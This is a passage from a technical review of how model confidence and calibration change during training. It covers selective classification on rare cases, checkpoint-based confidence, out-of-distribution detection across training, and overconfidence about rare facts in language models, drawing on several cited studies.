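Models can also have too little confidence in rare cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) discusses lending decisions in which a model is less certain about some groups because it has less data on them. Abstaining would then send more of these applicants to manual review, which is slower and less consistent. The case studies are hypothetical, so they do not show how often this happens. If it is common, it counts against the overconfidence claim, and rare cases lead to delays instead of confident mistakes.

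### Which part of the gap a rare group makes worse

The shortfall from perfect ranking has several possible causes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define the selective-classification gap at coverage c as the accuracy that perfect ranking would give minus the actual accuracy. If a classifier has accuracy a at full coverage, perfect ranking gives 100% for any c up to a, and a/c beyond that. They prove an upper bound on the gap:

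gap ≤ noise + approximation + ranking + sampling + other

| Component | What it covers | How a rare group could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Cases where the input does not settle the answer | Rare cases look identical to common ones |
| Approximation | A model too simple for the task | The model has no capacity left for exceptions |
| Ranking | Accepting the wrong cases | Rare cases get more confidence than they deserve |
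| Sampling | Chance variation in a finite test set | The test set contains few rare cases |
| Other | Imperfect training and changes in the data | Rare cases become more frequent after training |

Confident mistakes on recognisable rare cases belong to the ranking component, which is the accuracy lost when a classifier accepts a share c of cases but chooses the wrong ones. At the strictest threshold, the invented classifier with 50 rare cases accepts 20 of them, about 3% of its 620 answers, and gets 15 wrong. If it instead accepted 20 of the common cases with confidence between 0.80 and 0.95, of which 6.5% are wrong, it would make about 4 mistakes in total instead of 18. Total risk would fall from 2.9% to 0.7%, so the 20 rare cases account for most of the gap.

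This diagnosis depends on being able to tell from the input that a case is rare. If black ice looks exactly like wet tarmac, no ranking can separate them, and the mistakes count as noise. The components can also overlap, so the bound does not show exactly how much each contributes to the gap.

Common recalibration methods hardly affect ranking. They adjust the confidence values, for example turning every 0.95 into 0.85, but usually leave their order unchanged. A rare case and a common case that both had 0.95 still have equal confidence afterwards. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, on three CIFAR-100 networks. It lowered the ECE considerably but left the gap almost the same. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order.

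An evaluator can also check for ranking errors without naming any rare groups in advance, by training a second model to predict whether the first will be right on each input. If these predictions are more accurate than the first model's own confidence, that confidence could be better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The second model could learn to spot a rare group with many confident mistakes, provided the evaluator has enough examples of it.

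### Confidence from earlier checkpoints

If late training distorts confidence, earlier checkpoints may give better confidence estimates. Geifman and colleagues saved their CIFAR-100 network throughout 250 passes through the data. They measured how well each checkpoint's confidence ranked the 5,000 test pictures that the final network was most confident about. The ranking improved until about pass 130 and then steadily worsened, leaving the final network among the worst. For the 5,000 pictures with the lowest confidence, the ranking improved until the end.

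They suggest that a network assesses easy pictures reliably early on, but that later training disturbs these assessments because it concentrates on hard pictures. To recover the lost information, they averaged the confidence that checkpoints from the last 60% of training had in the final answer. Suppose the final network has a confidence of 0.99 for each of two pictures. The checkpoints' confidence was 0.99 throughout for the first picture, but for the second it was 0.40 for the first two thirds of this period and 0.99 after that. The averages are 0.99 and 0.60, so the second picture is now much more likely to fall below the threshold.

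This averaging improved the ranking in 39 of 42 comparisons across four image datasets. With 50 checkpoints and ordinary output probabilities, the excess area fell by 22% on CIFAR-100, 12% on pictures of house numbers, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on the much larger ImageNet. Calibrated probabilities improved too. On CIFAR-100, averaging 30 checkpoints lowered the Brier score from 0.178 to 0.137.

Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, used only the labels that the checkpoints predicted. Let t be the fraction of training completed, and let aₜ be 1 if the checkpoint at t disagreed with the final label and 0 if it agreed. Their score is

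score = Σ vₜ aₜ / Σ aₜ, with vₜ = 1 − t^0.05

The network answers if the score is above a threshold or if no checkpoint disagreed. Because vₜ shrinks over time, late disagreements lower the score most. With many evenly spaced checkpoints, a picture scores 0.18 if its label differed only during the first 5% of training, and 0.06 if it differed for the first 80%.

On CIFAR-10, this method could answer 91.2% of cases at a 2% error rate, compared with 85.8% for ordinary output probabilities. The advantage was larger under stricter error limits. At a 0.5% error rate on the house numbers, coverage (the share of cases answered) was 88.1%, compared with 70.0%. The best existing method did about as well but required changes to the training procedure, while this one needs only saved checkpoints. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that 10 checkpoints are enough when coverage is high, and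 that 25 to 50 work well over the full range of coverage.

These results complicate the peak claim. For the pictures a network finds easy, confidence ranked right and wrong answers best in the middle of training, which is when we would expect trouble if the peak claim were true. Some detectors of unfamiliar inputs also do best before training ends. But the excess area measures only how well confidence ranks answers, so confidence could still have been far too high then. Geifman and colleagues also sorted the pictures by the final network's confidence, not by how common they were, so a rare case would be in the "easy" half if the network was confidently wrong about it.

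Neither group of researchers reported results for rare cases, and the order in which networks learn gives reason for concern. Suppose the network from the earlier example, which relies on the background, classifies two photographs of ducks in a wood. For the first 80% of training, it labels both ducks as land birds, then it corrects its answer for only one of them. The corrected duck has a score of 0.06, so the network is likely to abstain on a picture it now gets right. No checkpoint disagreed about the other duck, so the network answers and is wrong. Averaging the checkpoints' confidence would lead to the same mistake, because they were confident in the wrong label from early on.

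Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a network can settle on a wrong label, which seems most likely for rare cases that resemble common ones. The method should work better on rare cases that look like nothing else in the training data, since different checkpoints will probably guess different labels for them. Researchers could test this by applying the method to Waterbirds and measuring risk separately for the 1.2% of training pictures that show water birds on land, and for new pictures of the same kind.

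## Detecting unfamiliar inputs as accuracy grows

Selective prediction works only if the network has a right answer to choose. If a classifier of dog breeds is shown a tractor, which is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, no breed is correct, and the network can only flag the input as unfamiliar. Several groups have tracked how well networks do this during training, and their results show when networks become too confident about things they have never learned.

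### Scores and thresholds

An OOD detector computes a score for each input, with higher scores for inputs that look more familiar. It accepts the input if the score is at least a threshold λ and flags it otherwise. Researchers usually set λ so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which requires no unfamiliar examples. They then report the false positive rate at this threshold, or FPR95:

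FPR95 = unfamiliar inputs accepted / all unfamiliar inputs

A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor (high) FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six collections of unfamiliar images. One common detector had an average AUROC of 0.92 but accepted 43% of the unfamiliar images at that threshold. If 1 in 100 inputs were unfamiliar, then out of 10,000 inputs this detector would flag 57 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

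Some researchers instead set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar ones that the detector flags by mistake. Both versions are called FPR95, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

Many scores depend on output confidence. The simplest is the highest output probability. The energy score uses the raw scores f_c that the network gives to each class c before it turns them into probabilities:

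energy score = log Σ e^(f_c), summed over the classes

An input with raw scores of 10, 0 and 0 has the same highest probability (0.9999) as one with 3, −7 and −7, because probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. The two inputs' energy scores are 10 and 3, so a detector that uses energy scores can rate the second input as more likely to be unfamiliar.

Other scores measure how far an input lies from the training data in feature space. The features h are the numbers that the last hidden layer computes for an input. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

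distance = minimum over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the training features in class c, and the matrix Σ describes how features vary around these averages. A deviation counts for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little.

Either kind of score can do worse than chance, even when the classifier makes no mistakes on familiar inputs. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two small artificial datasets. In the first, the unfamiliar points lay far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. The classifier was therefore more confident about them than about familiar points, so output probability had an AUROC of 0, while a distance score had an AUROC of 1. In the second, the unfamiliar points lay near the boundary, close to a few familiar outliers. Output probability had an AUROC of 1 and the distance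 score only 0.325.

On real images, Tajwar and colleagues compared four detectors across 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, and again none was consistently best: no detector beat another on all 16. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN, a refined output score, on 12 pairs with the full training set but on only 3 with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of estimating Σ from few examples, which suggests that distance scores may be least reliable where data are scarce.

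### Detection during a training run

According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that classifiers that were more accurate on familiar classes also tended to be better at recognising unfamiliar ones. If the same were true as a single network learns, success on common cases would make it more cautious about unfamiliar inputs, which is the opposite of what the spillover claim suggests.

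Zhu and colleagues followed a DenseNet-101 network through 100 epochs (passes through the data) of training on CIFAR-10. The energy score detected unfamiliar images best around epoch 60 and then got worse, although accuracy on new images of familiar kinds was still improving. After epoch 60 the network became more confident about both familiar and unfamiliar images, and their scores increasingly overlapped. An earlier checkpoint also detected unfamiliar images better than the final one on CIFAR-100, in a second type of network and under four schedules for the size of the training steps. The steady decline after epoch 60 is stronger evidence than these comparisons, because the best of many checkpoints will usually beat the last one by luck alone.

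They attribute this to the network memorising atypical images in the last part of training. To test this, they took the network from epoch 60 and trained it further on a few hundred images, either typical ones that it already classified correctly or atypical ones that it mostly got wrong. Across two types of network, two datasets and three sample sizes, training on atypical images led to a higher FPR95 than training on typical ones in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

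The harm in this experiment might come mainly from the size of the weight changes rather than from the images being atypical, because images that a network gets wrong produce larger gradients and so change its weights more. A fairer comparison would match the two groups of images for how much they changed the weights.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to make fully trained networks forget the atypical images. They switched off a small random share of the weights to estimate how high the training loss would be if the network got these images wrong. They then trained the intact network towards that loss, raising the loss whenever it fell below the estimate. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 43% to 33%, and accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell much more, from 75% to 65%, while FPR95 fell only from 78% to 74%.

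Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline in detection, because the loss on new images of familiar kinds kept falling. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy made almost no difference to detection in DenseNet-101. But some standard remedies for overfitting helped in the second type of network, where a stronger penalty on large weights lowered FPR95 from 58% to 50%. The same penalty made detection worse in DenseNet-101, so the two networks may have had somewhat different problems.

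### What epoch 60 means for the peak claim

These results are evidence against the claim that overconfidence peaks at the intermediate stage. The network was best at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones around epoch 60, when it had learned the typical images but still got many atypical ones wrong, which is close to the definition of that stage. If overconfidence were worst then, we would expect the network to have been unusually bad at telling them apart.

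The network's confidence in unfamiliar images was also still rising after epoch 60. Every answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong, so the network's overconfidence on these images equals its average confidence. There is no reason to expect further training to close this gap between confidence and accuracy, because a network cannot learn a class that is missing from its labels.

The atypical images themselves also showed little sign of an early peak. At epoch 60, most of the images that the network got wrong lay close to the boundary between classes, and the network was unsure about them. By contrast, the network in the earlier example relies on the background and is 95% confident that a duck in a wood is a land bird. CIFAR-10 has no such planted cue. An intermediate network may therefore be suitably unsure about exceptions that merely look odd, but badly overconfident about exceptions that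 a common rule gets wrong.

Zhu and colleagues identified atypical images by the network's errors rather than by how often similar images appeared. They measured detection with energy scores, which are not probabilities. Their results are therefore evidence against a general peak in overconfidence but do not measure the rare-case gap.

### Text classifiers

Longer training also made text classifiers worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) took three language models already trained on large amounts of text (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and trained each one further to classify film reviews, newsgroup posts or questions. They tested detectors on checkpoints from 1,000 to 20,000 steps, using text from other collections as the unfamiliar inputs. Detection got worse with longer training for every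 combination of model and detector except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa.

The classifiers had converged by about 3,000 steps, and their loss on held-out text did not rise afterwards. Most of the period therefore came after the intermediate stage, so the decline may be due more to the late growth in confidence described earlier than to learning atypical examples. But distance scores, which do not use output confidence, also got worse on BERT and DistilBERT. Further training must therefore have changed the features too, perhaps by removing distinctions that were not needed for classification.

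Colombo and colleagues recommend stopping training early. Their own detector averages the features from all layers, projects them onto many random directions, and checks how central the input is among training texts with the same predicted label. Averaged over all their tests, its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.90 for output probability. A better detector may therefore catch many of the unfamiliar inputs that an output score misses, although this one also got worse during training.

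### Fifty-six versions of one network

A different training method can also raise accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. It tested 21 detectors on eight collections of unfamiliar images, which ranged from objects similar to the familiar ones to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

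Detection improved with accuracy up to the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, then declined very slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that point, −0.082 beyond it, and 0.04 over all models. A correlation of −0.082 means that accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. It is statistically significant, but probably only because the calculation treats thousands of combinations of model, detector and test set as separate observations. It is safer to conclude that higher accuracy brings no general improvement in detection above the ResNet-50 baseline.

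The curve also compares different training methods rather than stages of learning. Most of the low-accuracy models were fully trained on images altered to fool them, which makes networks harder to fool but less accurate. The models more accurate than the baseline mostly used techniques such as blending pairs of training images. According to Krumpl and colleagues, strong versions of these techniques compress the features, so that familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The peak in the middle therefore reflects a change of method and cannot support or refute the peak claim.

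Part of the link between accuracy and detection is arithmetic. If a is accuracy on familiar images,

AUROC = a × AUROC(right) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong)

The two terms measure how well a detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier gets right and from those it gets wrong. The table gives typical values across the 56 models. KNN measures an image's distance to nearby training images in feature space, and GRAM compares the image's statistics from many layers with those of the training data.

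| Detector | Right familiar images vs unfamiliar | Wrong familiar images vs unfamiliar | Right vs wrong familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| KNN | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If these values stayed fixed while accuracy rose from 60% to 76%, the overall AUROC of output probability would rise from 0.82 to 0.85. This apparent improvement would come only from having fewer misclassified images to confuse with unfamiliar ones. GRAM would not improve. But the drop in misclassified images cannot fully explain how detection changes with accuracy, because detection rose and then fell even when Krumpl and colleagues looked only at familiar images that the classifier got right.

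The decline at higher accuracy was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct, which adjust the network's internal activations before scoring, and negligible for GRAM. SCALE nevertheless had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, with GRAM second. The particular pairing of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the model or the detector did alone. The type of unfamiliar image explained another 34%. A study that uses one detector on one model may therefore find that AUROC rises, falls or stays the same as accuracy grows.

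Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, trace these differences to how the features are arranged. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class tend to bunch tightly around their average. Scores that use class averages or boundaries did better when the bunching was tighter. They could predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new architecture from such measurements alone, without any unfamiliar inputs. The shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single detector.

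Longer training usually increases the bunching, so it could improve detection with some scores and worsen it with others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments by Harun and colleagues in which more bunching helped detection. The decline that Zhu and colleagues found therefore probably doesn't occur in all training.

### Comparing models and comparing checkpoints

The optimistic finding and the decline after epoch 60 can both be true, because the first compares finished models and the second compares stages of one model. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with DenseNet-101 and WRN-40-4, two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows each network before and after they made it forget atypical images.

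| Network | Version | Accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | Fully trained | 94.0% | 43% |
| DenseNet-101 | After forgetting | 92.8% | 33% |
| WRN-40-4 | Fully trained | 93.9% | 58% |
| WRN-40-4 | After forgetting | 92.7% | 40% |

Of the two fully trained networks, the more accurate one detects unfamiliar images better, although within each network the less accurate version detects them better. The two networks differ by only about 0.15 points in accuracy but by 16 points in FPR95. Accuracy can hardly explain such a large difference in detection, so something else about the architectures must matter.

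Detection performance can differ even more between architectures. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, tested several networks on images of random noise. ODIN had an AUROC of 0.95 with a DenseNet but only 0.06 with VGG16, an older design. An AUROC of 0.06 means that ODIN nearly always scored noise as more familiar than real photographs.

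Not every study of a single training run found a late decline. Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, tested three detectors at every tenth epoch, and reported that detection improved almost in proportion to the network's performance. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because accuracy and detection both start low and rise substantially, so their relationship over a whole run can be strongly positive even if detection declines near the end. The two groups also used different detectors and test images. A direct test would apply the same detectors to the same checkpoints and separately analyse the period after accuracy levels off.

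The peak claim is about how one learner changes, so only comparisons within a training run are relevant. Their results are mixed for late training, but none shows detection at its worst midway through.

### Unseen classes and rare hazards

Standard out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks use unfamiliar classes that share no labels with the training data. A rare hazard such as an icy road belongs to the task and has a correct response, so it would count as familiar on these benchmarks, and flagging it would count as a false alarm. If icy roads make up 1% of familiar inputs, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs could flag every icy road or none of them, and its FPR95 could be the same either way.

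For rare hazards, catching wrong answers on familiar inputs is often more useful than detecting unfamiliar inputs. GRAM was among the most dependable detectors of unfamiliar images in the 56-model study, but its AUROC for catching wrong answers on familiar ones was 0.50, the same as guessing. Output probability reached 0.85. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple probability scores were best at catching misclassified familiar images. But output probability fails when a network relies on a misleading cue, because the network then gives its mistakes high probability. A system that has to handle both unseen classes and rare hazards may need a separate detector for each.

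Rare hazards may also look more like common cases than most benchmark images do. When Zhu and colleagues made their CIFAR-10 network forget atypical images, FPR95 fell from 57% to 42% on textures. On CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training images, FPR95 stayed at 55%. Black ice looks more like wet tarmac than a texture looks like an aeroplane, so better detection of textures gives little assurance that a network would detect black ice better.

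If the atypical images include the only examples of a hazard, forgetting them could make that hazard more dangerous. The network would no longer classify it correctly, so safety would depend on the detector flagging it. Zhu and colleagues also developed a version that keeps the original network for classification and uses a pruned copy for detection. This preserves accuracy, but someone would still have to check whether the copy flags the hazard.

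Tajwar and colleagues argue that the usual out-of-distribution (OOD) problem is too broad and point to narrower tests. One withholds a class similar to the others. Another uses images of familiar classes damaged in new ways. This second test is closer to a rare hazard because each image still has a correct label, such as "stop sign" for a stop sign under snow. An evaluator can therefore measure both accuracy and confidence on these images and calculate the gap between them at every checkpoint.

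## Familiar names and popular answers in language models

Most people, places and films appear only a few times, if at all, in the text that language models learn from. Yet a language model can nearly always produce a plausible name when someone asks who directed an obscure film. The most direct evidence on how confidence in such answers develops comes from experiments with small models and invented people.

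### Learning facts about people who don't exist

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained language models on artificial biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. A program wrote a new biography each time a person appeared by filling in stock sentences and shuffling them. The researchers tested the models on each person with sentence patterns not used for that person in training, so repeating a memorised sentence would not help. The standard set-up had 64,000 people, each of whom appeared about 32 times during training.

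The model learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned which answers were possible, such as the names of cities, but nothing about individuals. In the second, its performance stayed flat at the level of an ideal guesser who knows only the overall statistics of the answers. In the third, it gradually learned which attributes belonged to which person.

The length of the flat phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this phase, the model developed the connections it needed for recall, and its attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier words to use) shifted towards the person's name. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns from a model that had already passed this phase, the flat phase disappeared.

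They also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Only one response to such a person is well calibrated. There are 800 possible birthplaces, all equally likely, so the model should give each a probability of 1/800. Its average loss would then be

log 800 ≈ 6.68

Higher confidence in any one city raises the average loss. If the model gives one city a 50% probability and spreads the rest evenly, the loss is 7.37, and at 90% it is 8.97.

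The loss on unseen people rose above the ideal level shortly after the flat phase, just as the model began to learn about the people in its training data. The model therefore began giving confident false answers as it gained real knowledge. It was still less confident about unseen people than about people it had seen, so its confidence gave some indication of whether it had learned about a person.

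This is the best evidence so far for the spillover claim that competence on common cases raises confidence on others. It also counts against the idea that confidence grows with training time alone, because the model trained throughout the flat phase without becoming overconfident about unseen people. However, the new recall connections could have caused both the knowledge and the false confidence.

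The claim that overconfidence peaks requires it to rise early and fall later. The experiment supports the rise but cannot test the fall, because unseen people are out-of-distribution inputs, not rare cases.

A language model may answer confidently about a name it has never seen because of how it stores facts. Some of its layers work like a lookup table, with names as keys and attributes as entries. A new name matches no key exactly but may resemble several, so the model could return someone else's birthplace. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that confident errors might increase as the table holds more names. They left this for later work, although gradually adding people during training made little difference to their results.

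The false confidence also made it harder to teach the model about new people. When the researchers trained a finished model on new biographies, it lost much of its earlier knowledge within a few hundred steps while learning very little about the new people. They attribute the slow start partly to the confident errors, which the model had to unlearn first.

### When some people appear more often

Real text mentions a few people constantly and most people hardly ever. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and made the probability of choosing person i proportional to

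i^(−α)

With α = 0, everyone appears equally often, and larger values make the people at the top of the list more frequent. The flat phase was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. If α is 0.7 and there are 64,000 people, the first person appears about 2,300 times as often as the last, who appears about ten times in 16,000 training steps.

With uneven data, the model developed its recall connections sooner because it saw the frequent people so often, but then learned the attributes of the rare people more slowly. Confident false answers begin when the flat phase ends, so uneven data should make them start earlier and should lengthen the intermediate stage before the model learns the rare people.

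One of Zucchet and colleagues' experiments produced this stage almost exactly. Its training data covered 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the others. After training, the model answered confidently and correctly about the celebrities but was right only about half the time about the other 120,000 people, each of whom it had seen about 11 times. More training on those 120,000 raised accuracy on them to nearly 70%. The paper reports accuracy for the rarer people but not average confidence, which is needed to calculate the rare-case gap. Measuring that confidence at every checkpoint would be an easy and fairly direct test of the peak claim.

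### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Developers also train commercial assistants to say when they don't know something, which these small models never learned to do. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined what makes one such assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answer or decline. The researchers broke its internal activity into features, patterns that respond to recognisable concepts. One group of features favours declining and is active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress the first group. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", an invented name.

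This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When they artificially activated the familiar-name features during a question about Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. These features can cause false answers, but it is less clear how often they do so in ordinary use, because the researchers studied few prompts and their method captures only part of the model's computation.

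The mechanism would be a spillover in which reading about a person's career makes the model more willing to answer questions about that person's childhood, even if it has read nothing about it. Suppose a model recognises a name after 10 mentions and then stops declining questions about that person. If one mention in 50 gives the person's birthplace, and the model has to read the birthplace five times to learn it, it learns the birthplace after about 250 mentions. Between 10 and 250 mentions, it answers questions about the birthplace without knowing it.

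In this invented example, false answers are more likely for moderately famous people than for either celebrities or completely unknown people. If mentions of a person are spread evenly through training, false answers about that person are most likely partway through. An evaluator who sorts questions only by the person's fame would miss another kind of rare case, obscure facts about celebrities.

### Are wrong answers more popular?

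A model that lacks a fact can still lower its training loss by making a generic guess. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives the example of predicting that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. Such a guess is harmless if the model gives it suitably low confidence.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested whether models do so. They asked language models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured how popular each person or place was by counting the Wikipedia language editions that had a page about it. To measure how strongly the subject of a question was associated with the answer, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mentioned both. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer.

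About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. Roughly another 20% to 40% were more strongly associated with the question than the right answer was, such as a film's producer in place of its director. A random guess from the same pool of names would be more popular than the right answer about half the time, so the 40% to 70% range is less striking than it looks. The table shows the median number of language editions for questions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) got wrong.

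| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| ChatGPT's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |

The pattern in the paper's title is clear for birthplaces, weak for songs and reversed for films. ChatGPT also gave the same wrong birthplaces repeatedly. It named only 13 different cities per 100 wrong answers, compared with about 80 different answers per 100 wrong ones for films and songs.

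Language models were more confident in wrong answers about films and songs when the question and answer were more strongly associated. After controlling for popularity, the rank correlation on films was between 0.18 and 0.27 for five open models and 0.50 for ChatGPT. On songs, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. The correlation was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones.

For birthplaces, this correlation was close to zero, but all three models tested were slightly more confident in their wrong answers when the player was better known, with correlations of about 0.16. The known-name mechanism would produce such a link, although these correlations are small and could have other causes.

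Association is usually a good guide to the right answer. When ChatGPT named the right director, a median of nine articles mentioned both the director and the film, compared with two when it named the wrong one. But association can mislead a model, as the background did in the bird photographs. Ni and colleagues had no access to the models' training data and acknowledge that their results are correlations, so the results do not show that popularity causes overconfidence.

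### What popularity adds to calibration

Ni and colleagues then trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right from the language model's confidence and the three measures of popularity and association. The average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Their control experiment shows that most of the improvement in ECE came from something other than the popularity information. The next table compares corrections that use confidence alone with corrections that also use association.

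| Information used | ECE, balanced data | AUROC, balanced data | ECE, original data | AUROC, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.356 | 0.839 | 0.513 | 0.836 |
| Confidence | 0.052 | 0.840 | 0.031 | 0.835 |
| Confidence and association | 0.050 | 0.877 | 0.041 | 0.876 |

When a model's accuracy was below 25% or above 75%, the researchers balanced the data by discarding answers until half were right and half were wrong. Before correction, expected calibration error (ECE) was worse on the original data than on the balanced data, but the correction that used confidence alone removed nearly all of it there too. Fitting this correction lowered the models' confidence, which was generally too high.

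Association also improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which a general correction hardly affects. The benefit was smaller on question types the correcting network had not trained on, where AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.845 and ECE got slightly worse. Ni and colleagues did not report calibration separately for common and rare questions.

### Common and rare facts compared

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the most popular third of facts in PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, with the least popular third, measuring popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. The models gave a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer. If a model answered "I don't know", it then had to give a best guess and a confidence in that guess, so the calibration figures cover every question.

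| Model | Facts | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Common | 60% | 0.073 | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | Rare | 30% | 0.201 | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | Common | 54% | 0.264 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | Rare | 21% | 0.479 | 69% |

The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. Although ECE does not show the direction of the errors, GPT-4o mini's figures on rare facts are extreme enough to settle it. Let O be the contribution of overconfident bins to ECE and U the contribution of underconfident ones. Then

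ECE = O + U

rare-case gap = O − U = ECE − 2U

Confidence cannot fall below zero, so U cannot exceed overall accuracy, which is 0.213. The gap is therefore at least 0.479 − 0.426 = 0.053 and could be as large as 0.479. It is probably near the upper end, because GPT-4o mini assigned a confidence between 0.9 and 1 to most of the answers it gave, including many wrong ones. For GPT-5 mini, the same calculation cannot rule out underconfidence.

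Part of the difference between common and rare facts may come from how the researchers sorted the PopQA questions. They used the page views of the answer, not of the person or thing the question is about. Suppose a well-calibrated guesser answers "London" with 20% confidence whenever it doesn't know a birthplace. It is underconfident when the right answer is London and overconfident when it is a village. The same problem arises with the ideal searcher who misses rare targets. Sorting the questions by their subject would avoid it here.

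The experiment also measured behaviour. In one version of the prompt, the models earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one and earned 0.4 for saying "I don't know". The prompt also listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns more points on average when

p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7

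A well-calibrated model that maximised its points would therefore get at most 30% of its answers wrong. On rare facts, GPT-4o mini answered about 40% of the questions and got 57% of those wrong. GPT-5 mini got 53% of its answers wrong.

These mistakes may have come partly from the model ignoring the scoring. Without the list of principles, GPT-5 mini got 41.8% of its answers wrong across all of PopQA when a wrong answer lost 1 point. Raising the penalty to 100 points made answering worthwhile only above 99.4% confidence, but the model still got 42.5% wrong. In this test, its behaviour is therefore a poor measure of its confidence.

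GPT-4o mini was better at choosing when to abstain on rare facts than on common ones. With the full prompt, it abstained on 72% of the rare questions it would have got wrong, compared with 58% of the common ones, and it also withheld fewer right answers on rare questions. A model can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better on rare facts, even though its stated confidence is much worse calibrated on them.

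### Less certain about rare entities

Several studies find that models are less certain about rare entities, which seems to contradict the overconfidence claim. But lower confidence is compatible with a larger gap between confidence and accuracy:

change in gap = fall in accuracy − fall in confidence

A model can be less confident on rare cases than on common ones and still be more overconfident. If its accuracy is 30 points lower on rare cases and its confidence is only 10 points lower, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points larger.

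Common and rare entities are hard to compare mainly because people ask different questions about them. *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by asking the same multiple-choice question about two entities of the same type, one common and one rare. For example, a question about the main purpose of a legal code can apply to a famous code and an obscure one. The paper measures an entity's frequency by its number of links in DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The common entities averaged about 630 links and the rare ones about 76.

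GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stated their uncertainty as a percentage. Confidence in the table is 100 minus this number. All figures are percentage points.

| Model | Prompt | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence | Gap, common | Gap, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Question only | 11.8 | 4.8 | +0.9 | +7.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | With examples | 12.0 | 12.4 | −10.5 | −10.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Reason first | 11.9 | 1.7 | +3.2 | +13.3 |
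| GPT-4o | Question only | 8.1 | 16.8 | −8.0 | −16.7 |
| GPT-4o | With examples | 7.4 | 17.4 | −22.3 | −32.3 |
| GPT-4o | Reason first | 6.9 | 8.0 | −2.8 | −3.8 |

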